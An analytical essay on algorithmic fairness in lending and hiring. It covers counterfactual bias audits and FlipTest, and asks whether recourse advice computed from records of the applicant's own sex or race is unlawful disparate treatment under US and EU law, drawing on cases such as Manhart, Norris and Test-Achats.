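The objection has less force against the test for explicit bias, which only checks how a decision rule responds to a change in the race recorded in a file. Nobody has to imagine the applicant's life as a person of another race. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) describes such a test for predictions of reoffending, which checks whether they change more often in one direction than in the other. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated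 Hiring* (2026) extends the idea to proxies by neutralising them and measuring how the decision changes. This method needs neither a causal model nor a similarity measure, but someone still has to identify the proxies.

### Pairing whole groups without a causal model

Black, Yeom and Fredrikson (2019), in *FlipTest*, find each woman's male counterpart without a causal model. They use *optimal transport*, which pairs two whole groups so that the average cost of the pairings is as small as possible. If the groups are the same size, the method looks for the one-to-one pairing f that minimises:

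(1/n) Σᵢ c(xᵢ, f(xᵢ))

Here xᵢ is a woman's profile, f(xᵢ) is her counterpart's, and c is the cost of pairing them. The researchers add up the differences between the two profiles and square the total, so one very distant pair has a higher cost than several fairly close pairs combined.

Suppose three women have savings of 2, 4 and 6, three men have savings of 4, 6 and 8, and the bank requires at least 6. The man closest to the woman with 4 also has 4, and the bank refuses both. But if the method pairs these two, and pairs the woman and man who each have 6, it must pair the woman with 2 with the man with 8, and the squared differences in savings total 36. Pairing the women with 2, 4 and 6 with the men with 4, 6 and 8, respectively, lowers the total to 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The woman with 4 is then paired with the man with 6, whom the bank approves.

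The people whose decision differs from their counterpart's form the *flipset*. In a synthetic hiring test, Black and colleagues examined a model that hired 30% of women and 27% of men, which looks almost equal. Of 10,000 women, the model rejected 715 whose male counterparts it hired, and hired 1,215 whose counterparts it rejected. The 715 rejected women tended to have shorter hair, and the 1,215 hired women tended to have longer hair. The model used hair length as a proxy for gender, which made the hiring rates nearly equal but disadvantaged women with short hair.

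Equal outcomes can also hide differences in how a model reaches its decisions. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, matched people with nearest-neighbour counterparts and compared how much each feature contributed to the model's prediction for each person. They found large differences even in credit models that met standard tests of equal outcomes.

On law school data, FlipTest found 835 applicants whose prediction differed from their counterpart's, while a published causal model found 811. The similar totals are encouraging, but the applicants FlipTest identified tended to have higher grades and exam scores. The model being tested also used race directly, which made bias easier for both methods to detect.

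FlipTest does not require a causal model, but using it still involves a judgement about the groups. In the savings example, it pairs the poorest woman with the poorest man and the richest with the richest, as if the whole gap between the groups should be disregarded. Whether that is right depends on what caused the gap. If people in one group have more arrests because police watch them more closely, pairing them with people who have fewer arrests may be fair. If the arrests reflect a difference in behaviour, the same pairing could make a justified decision look discriminatory. Black and colleagues treat a flipset as a reason to investigate further, because it proves neither that group membership caused the difference in decisions nor that the difference is unjustified.

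The pairings are also approximate. They come from a neural network, because exact pairings changed too much from one sample to another. When the network paired two groups drawn from the same distribution, 315 people still ended up in the flipset, although an exact pairing with unlimited data would have put nobody there.

### Separate searches for advice and audit

A bank needs a constrained search for advice and an unconstrained one for auditing. The audit search lets every feature vary, including sex, race and marital status, and uses approved and refused cases from every group. It requires access to the protected attributes, but the bank can store them separately so that the decision rule cannot use them.

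The audit should come before the search for advice. For the woman with a total of 40, the search would recommend adding 6, while the audit would show that the bank would have approved her if she were a man. If the bank sent only the advice, she would have to save more to meet a threshold that it should not have applied to her. Huang and Grote note that an institution can choose to disclose only the explanations that suit it, which is a reason to let someone outside the bank run the audit or check its results.

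Changing the recorded sex would not reverse the decision for every woman affected. The bank would still refuse the woman in the four-case example if she were recorded as a man, because her total is only 34. To detect the higher threshold in her case, the audit has to compare how much she would need to add to her total to be approved under each recorded sex.

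## Disparate treatment when protected status selects the past cases

A bank that never advises anyone to change sex may believe that its advice cannot discriminate by sex. The argument is:

1. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute.
2. A system that only gives advice could do this only by telling people to change that attribute.
3. This system never does so.
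4. It therefore cannot commit disparate treatment.

The second premise is false, because sex can determine what advice a person gets even if the advice never mentions it.

### Same finances, different advice

As before, s is an applicant's sex and z is the rest of the profile. If Eₛ stands for the approved past cases of that sex, the within-group rule gives:

advice = search(z, Eₛ)

Two applicants with the same z get different advice whenever the two sets of records lead to different targets. So in the four-case example, a woman could face a change of 14 and a man with the same finances a change of 5, even though the threshold is the same for everyone.

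A rule that everyone learns from their own group can treat a particular woman worse than a particular man, even though the rule is symmetrical. US courts have rejected symmetry as a defence in other settings. In *Loving v. Virginia* (1967), the Supreme Court struck down a state's ban on interracial marriage despite the state's argument that the ban punished both spouses equally.

Under the fixed-attribute rule, the system can search everyone's approved cases, E, and test the new figures z′ with the applicant's own sex:

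advice = search(z, E), subject to h(s, z′) = 1

If the distance ignores sex and the system allows everyone the same changes, sex can affect the advice here only through the decision rule h. Holding the attribute fixed therefore need not create disparate treatment, although it can pass on disparate treatment that already exists.

An auditor can tell the two causes apart by changing the sex that the search uses to select records while keeping the sex that the decision rule receives the same. Any change in the advice must then come from the change in which records were selected.

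### Pension tables in *Manhart* and *Norris*

The US Supreme Court considered a similar practice in pensions in *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department had used mortality tables and its own experience to predict that its 2,000 female employees would live a few years longer on average than its 10,000 male employees. Women and men with the same age, salary and length of service got equal monthly pensions, so the average woman's pension cost more in total. The department therefore made women contribute 14.84% more than comparable men, which left the women with less take-home pay.

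The Court held that this violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination in employment. Both sides accepted that women live longer on average, but many of the women who had paid the higher rate would die earlier than the average man. Title VII protects individuals, so "even a true generalization about the class" could not justify charging them more. The Court's test was whether the employer had treated a person in a way that "but for that person's sex would be different", and the higher rate clearly met it.

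The department argued that it had charged for longevity, not sex. The Court answered that sex was the only factor in the calculation. The department also argued that equal contributions would make men subsidise women. The Court pointed out that group insurance always involves such subsidies, for example from healthy people to the sick.

U.S. Supreme Court's *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983) concerned the payments that people receive after retirement. Arizona let its employees put off part of their wages and later turn the money into a monthly income for life, from companies that the state had selected. Education Week (1983) reported that Nathalie Norris would get $320 a month, while a man who had invested the same amount would get $354. The insurers had set the payments so that the two policies had about the same value at retirement:

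value = Σₜ (payment in month t, discounted to retirement) × (probability of being alive in month t)

The tables gave women a higher probability of being alive in later months, so each payment to a woman had to be lower. One company used only a men's table and treated each woman as a man six years younger.

The Court held, by five votes to four, that this was also sex discrimination. Treating the two policies as equal in value required using sex to predict how long each person would live, which *Manhart* had ruled out. It did not matter that employees had chosen to join the plan, or that they could have taken a lump sum on equal terms. Arizona could not blame the insurers, because it had selected them and offered their terms to its staff.

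The within-group rule closely resembles these tables. It uses women's records to predict what an individual woman can achieve and may then set her a higher target than a man with the same finances. *Norris* also suggests that a bank could not avoid responsibility by buying the system from a software company.

The main difference is that the pension rules reduced the women's pay or retirement income, while an applicant loses nothing from advice unless she acts on it. Both cases also applied Title VII, an employment statute. US courts often borrow reasoning from Title VII in credit cases, but no rule requires them to extend these decisions to advice.

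### Test scores compared within racial groups

The General Aptitude Test Battery was a US government test that state employment offices used to decide which job seekers to refer to employers. From 1981, the US Employment Service promoted a method that compared Black, Hispanic and all other test-takers only with people in their own group:

reported score = 100 × (people in the group who scored the same or lower) / (people in the group)

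Suppose a raw score equals or exceeds the scores of 70% of Black test-takers and 40% of people in the third group. An employer would see a 70 for a Black applicant and a 40 for a white applicant who gave the same answers.

In 1989, a National Research Council committee supported some form of score adjustment. It reported that the test predicted job performance only moderately well, and that racial groups differed more in test scores than in performance. Using raw scores would therefore wrongly exclude a larger share of the capable workers in the lower-scoring groups than in the others.

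The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars employers from adjusting test scores, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin when selecting or referring people for jobs or promotions. The ban also covers adjustments that help a disadvantaged group.

The ban does not directly cover advice, because telling a rejected applicant what to aim for does not change the test result. But it could apply if the employer promised to honour the advice, as Venkatasubramanian and Alfano suggest institutions should. Suppose a within-group search sets a target score of 70 for a rejected man and 80 for a rejected woman. If the employer guarantees to accept each of them at that score, it is using different cutoffs for men and women, which could make the advice unlawful.

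Employers also face a broader restriction under Title VII, which forbids them to classify applicants by race or sex in a way that tends to deprive anyone of job opportunities. Splitting past cases by sex is a form of classification, so the dispute would be about whether worse advice deprives someone of an opportunity.

### Insurance prices in the European Union

Life insurers in some EU countries used to charge men more than women for the same cover. The basic calculation is:

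expected cost = probability of death during the policy × amount paid

Suppose the probability is 1.2% for men and 0.8% for women, and the policy pays €100,000. The expected cost is €1,200 for a man and €800 for a woman. With equal numbers of each, a single price would be €1,000 before the insurer's expenses and profit.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) explains that under Article 5(1) of the directive, which covers equal treatment in goods and services, the use of sex in the calculation must not lead to different premiums or benefits for individuals in new contracts. But Article 5(2) let member states opt out if sex was a determining factor in the risk and they had accurate data to prove it, according to *CJEU* (2011), a summary by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA). Belgium used the opt-out for life insurance,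 and the consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union declared the opt-out invalid in *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2011), on narrower grounds than the US Supreme Court's. It reasoned that the directive treated women and men as being in comparable situations, and that an exception with no time limit would allow unequal treatment to continue indefinitely. The ruling took effect on 21 December 2012 (Pinsent Masons, *Test-Achats*), which gave insurers time to change their prices.

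The Court's adviser, Juliane Kokott, had gone further in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2010). She argued that insurers were using sex as a convenient substitute for things that affect life expectancy more directly, such as diet, smoking and working conditions. Her criticism applies to the within-group rule, which uses sex as a substitute for the circumstances that make a change easy or hard. But her opinion did not bind the Court, and the judgment does not rest on that argument.

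The case shows that accurate statistics about women and men do not necessarily justify treating individuals differently. It applies to loan advice only by analogy, because Article 5 covers insurance and related financial services. For an ordinary loan, the relevant rule is the directive's general ban on direct discrimination. Direct discrimination occurs when someone treats a person less favourably on grounds of sex than they treat, have treated or would treat another person in a comparable situation. A similar directive covers race and ethnic origin.

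The words "would treat" mean that a woman does not need to find a real man with the same finances to compare herself with. Running the search again with her sex changed might provide the comparison, if a court accepted that the two applicants were in comparable situations. EU law also has no general defence for direct discrimination that served a reasonable purpose. The directive allows services for one sex where there is a good reason, such as a women's refuge, but a lender that advises both sexes would struggle to use that exception.

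### Is advice part of the credit decision?

The most obvious defence is that the bank makes its decision before it gives any advice. The applicant can ignore the advice, and the bank will judge her next application by its usual rule.

US credit law covers more than the decision to lend. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans lenders from discriminating in "any aspect of a credit transaction" on the basis of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. Regulation B, which implements the act, interprets this to include every aspect of an applicant's dealings with a lender about an application. In a 1994 joint policy statement, federal agencies listed giving people different information or services because of a protected attribute, including information about lending standards, as an example of unlawful discrimination.

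The rule against disparate treatment seems to cover advice on meeting a lender's standards. Suppose a loan officer told male applicants how to qualify with small changes and gave women with the same finances a much longer list. Few people would excuse the officer because the advice was optional. A system that did the same should not be excused because it found the lists by searching records.

The defence has some merit on the question of harm. A woman who never intended to reapply may have lost nothing, but one who spends two years saving more than she needs has lost time and perhaps the house or business the loan was for. In *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee who challenges a discriminatory transfer must show some harm to the terms of her job, but the harm need not be significant. If courts took the same approach to credit, an unnecessarily high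 savings target might count as enough harm.

The defence is strongest for an adviser who is independent of the lender. ECOA applies to creditors, including some businesses that regularly refer people to lenders, but a charity that helps people manage debt might fall outside it. The Supreme Court placed a similar limit on *Manhart* when it said that an employer could give every retiree an equal sum to spend on the open market. But a bank that commissions the advice and sends it out under its own name is closer to Arizona's position.

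### Does it matter that the advice is meant to help?

Separating men's and women's records can protect women from advice that works only for men, and a bank might defend the practice on that ground. As the four-case example showed, this protection matters when the decision rule requires more from women. But a bank with such a rule is already discriminating, so its defence of the advice depends on a practice it should stop.

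Good intentions do not generally excuse explicit classification by sex in US law. In *International Union, UAW v. Johnson Controls* (1991), a battery manufacturer barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, in order to protect any children they might have. The Supreme Court held that the absence of a malevolent motive did not make the policy neutral. Similarly, the ban on adjusting test scores by race applies even though the adjustment was meant to help the people whose scores it raised.

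ECOA allows lenders to help particular groups through *special purpose credit programs*, which offer credit to disadvantaged people or meet special social needs. Lenders that met certain conditions could once define such a programme by race or sex. In its 2026 rule, the CFPB prohibited lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex as the characteristic that participants must share, and added further requirements for profit-making lenders. Lee (2026), in *CFPB rescinds 2020 advisory opinion affecting SPCP offerings*, reported that the agency also withdrew its earlier guidance on these programmes in June. A bank now has little scope to use these programmes to justify within-group advice as targeted help.

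Helping one group can also put another at a disadvantage. If the approved women in the records have lower figures than the approved men, refused men will get harder targets than refused women from a within-group search. US discrimination law also protects men. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs from a majority group do not have to meet a higher standard of proof under Title VII.

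### Does it matter that the conditions are real?

*Manhart* is a serious obstacle to the best defence of the within-group rule, the argument from attainability. The difference in longevity between men and women was real, large enough to affect the cost of pensions, and probably better documented than any group difference in how hard loan advice is to follow. The Court still refused to let the employer apply it to individuals. It also observed that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the gap, so separate tables could make a social difference look innate. In *Norris*, the Court added that an employer could not use race or sex as a proxy for a job skill that was hard to test, even if the two were correlated.

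The within-group rule is less crude than a mortality table, but it still excludes a man's record solely because he is a man, however closely his circumstances match those of the woman applying. The pension schemes required every woman to accept the same average, while the search selects women whose finances are similar to the applicant's. It also affects only a suggestion, which she can correct if it does not fit her life. A defender of the rule can use these differences to distinguish the pension cases.

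A lender can avoid the problem by matching applicants on their circumstances instead of their protected status. CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* forbids lenders to ask about birth control, plans to have children or the ability to have them. But lenders may ask about the number and ages of an applicant's dependents and the related costs, as long as they do so without regard to sex or marital status. A system could use the answers to match a single father with other people who are raising children alone. The lender would have to make sure it was not using family size as a proxy for sex.

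### Collecting and using the protected attribute

A within-group search also requires data on each person's group. In most credit transactions, the same section of Regulation B forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A form may offer titles such as Ms. or Mr., but it must state that choosing one is optional.

Mortgages are the main exception. Lenders have to collect information on race, ethnicity and sex for many home loans so that regulators can monitor the lenders. A lender may also ask for protected information in a *self-test* of its own compliance with ECOA. It must tell applicants that they do not have to answer, that the information is for monitoring, and that the law prohibits it from using their answers to discriminate. Using those answers to decide which records will inform someone's advice would be hard to reconcile with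 that notice.

A lender may be allowed to collect an attribute without being allowed to use it for every purpose. Regulation B forbids lenders to consider race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, unless the law permits or requires it. Read in its ordinary sense, this rules out restricting the search to past cases of the applicant's own sex or race, even if she cannot show that she got worse advice. Estimating sex from first names would not get around the rule, because the lender would still be considering sex.

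A fixed-attribute system can avoid this difficulty by leaving sex out of both the decision rule and the search. This is the natural choice for a car loan, because the bank usually may not ask about the applicant's sex. The audit described earlier still requires the protected attribute, which lenders can legally collect for that purpose through self-testing.

### Reasons for refusal

Holding an attribute fixed can hide why a lender refused someone, which creates its own legal risk. When a US lender refuses credit, it must give the applicant specific reasons or tell her she has a right to them. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender that uses credit scoring may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the refusal.

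The bank would have approved the woman with a total of 40 if she had been a man. If it listed her income and savings as the reasons for its advice, the list would be misleading. A notice that named sex as a reason would be accurate, but it would also reveal that the bank had violated ECOA.

The problem can arise even when nobody has broken the law. ECOA allows certain credit-scoring systems to consider age, within limits. If an applicant lost most of her points because she was young, the lender has to tell her so, even though all she can do is wait. A past loan default may also be a principal reason for the lender's decision, even though she cannot undo it. Features like these have to be included in the search for reasons but should be held fixed in the search for advice.

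The within-group rule can distort reasons in a different way. One method accepted in the commentary compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The table gives an invented example for a refused woman.

| | Points for income | Points for savings | Largest shortfall |
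|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 12 | 10 | |
| Everyone just above the pass mark | 20 | 15 | Income, by 8 |
| Women just above the pass mark | 15 | 20 | Savings, by 10 |

If the lender compared her only with women, the main reason for her refusal would change from income to savings. A man with the same points could get a different reason, even though the same scoring system refused them both. The lender could list both factors here, but a real system may score dozens, and the commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It allows other methods of choosing reasons only if they give substantially similar results.

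US lenders can meet the duty to give reasons without offering advice on recourse. A notice may say "length of residence" without explaining that the applicant moved too recently or how long she should wait. Lenders that do offer advice should keep it separate from the reasons.

The CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 that applied these rules to decisions by complex algorithms. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the statute and the regulation.

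EU law has moved closer to requiring something like a counterfactual explanation. In February 2025, in the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice held that people in that position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. It suggested that the company might meet this duty by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. The Court did not say which data a company may hold fixed when making that comparison, but an explanation that left out a decisive attribute would hardly describe the principles actually applied.

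### Changes to US law in 2025 and 2026

Recent changes in US policy have mainly concerned disparate impact. Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on April 23, 2025, set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority, and the CFPB and other agencies to review their pending cases under ECOA. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and this one left disparate treatment unlawful.

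KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) describes the CFPB's two 2026 rules on Regulation B as carrying out presidential directives on fair lending. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the agency adopted the first, the April rule on disparate impact, as proposed in November 2025, although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it.

The same rule narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants. The CFPB says the ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate and no longer covers those that merely create a negative impression. A woman who gave up after getting an intimidating savings target would therefore find it harder to argue that the bank had discouraged her. Her better argument would be that it had treated her less favourably than a man.

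The second rule, issued in May, concerns data on small business lending. Among other changes, it ends the requirement for lenders to report why they refused applications. This will make it harder for outsiders to find out whether women and men with similar businesses get different explanations.

Fixed-attribute advice can be harder for women to follow because of proxies, even if the system never uses sex. That would be disparate impact, so the April rule weakens any ECOA claim about it. The within-group rule, however, uses sex or race explicitly, so the main objection to it remains as strong as before. The Fair Housing Act also covers mortgages, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate-impact claims.

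Two lawsuits could overturn the April rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, DC, in May 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that they did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case continues, and that written arguments run until January 12, 2027. The second, which Rouzer describes, is before a federal court in Massachusetts and also challenges the changes on discouragement and special purpose programmes. Until a court decides otherwise, lenders are subject to the amended regulation.

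### Sensitive data in the European Union

In the EU, the data rules depend on which attribute the system uses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data on race or ethnic origin, religion, health and several other matters. A company may process such data only under one of a few exceptions, such as explicit consent. Sex is not on the list, so a lender needs only an ordinary legal basis to record an applicant's sex but needs one of these exceptions to record her race.

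Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act makes an exception that allows providers of high-risk systems to process specially protected data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants. The provider must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other organisations, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the storage period has ended. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending this permission to other AI systems.

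The exception suits an audit, in which someone tests whether a system treats ethnic groups differently and then repairs it. It suits a within-group search poorly, because the search would use each applicant's ethnicity to decide what they are told for as long as the system gave advice. That would be true even if a lender argued that separate advice corrects a bias towards the majority's records. Permission to process data is also no defence against a claim of direct discrimination.

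The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which member states have to apply from 20 November 2026, also prohibits lenders from using specially protected data to assess a consumer's creditworthiness. It leaves open whether advice after a refusal counts as part of that assessment.

### Questions that no court has answered

No court appears to have ruled on whether algorithmic recourse advice can itself be unlawful discrimination. In the United States, the main uncertainty is whether a more demanding recommendation counts as less favourable treatment when the credit decision was the same. The wording of ECOA and Regulation B, and the reasoning in *Manhart* and *Norris*, suggest that it can. A court might still treat a recommendation differently from a charge, or find that an applicant who ignored the advice suffered no harm.

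In the EU, a court would have to decide whether a woman and a man with the same finances are in a comparable situation. A lender would say they are not, because the same change is harder for one of them. *Test-Achats* makes that argument difficult to apply to insurance prices, but the judges relied on the wording and purpose of a particular directive.

An applicant may have trouble bringing such a case, since she sees only her own advice and has no reason to suspect that a man got an easier target. But once she obtained the system's documentation, the within-group rule would be unusually easy to prove, because the instruction to separate the records by sex would be in the code. In most discrimination cases, the claimant has to infer from patterns or remarks that sex played a part.
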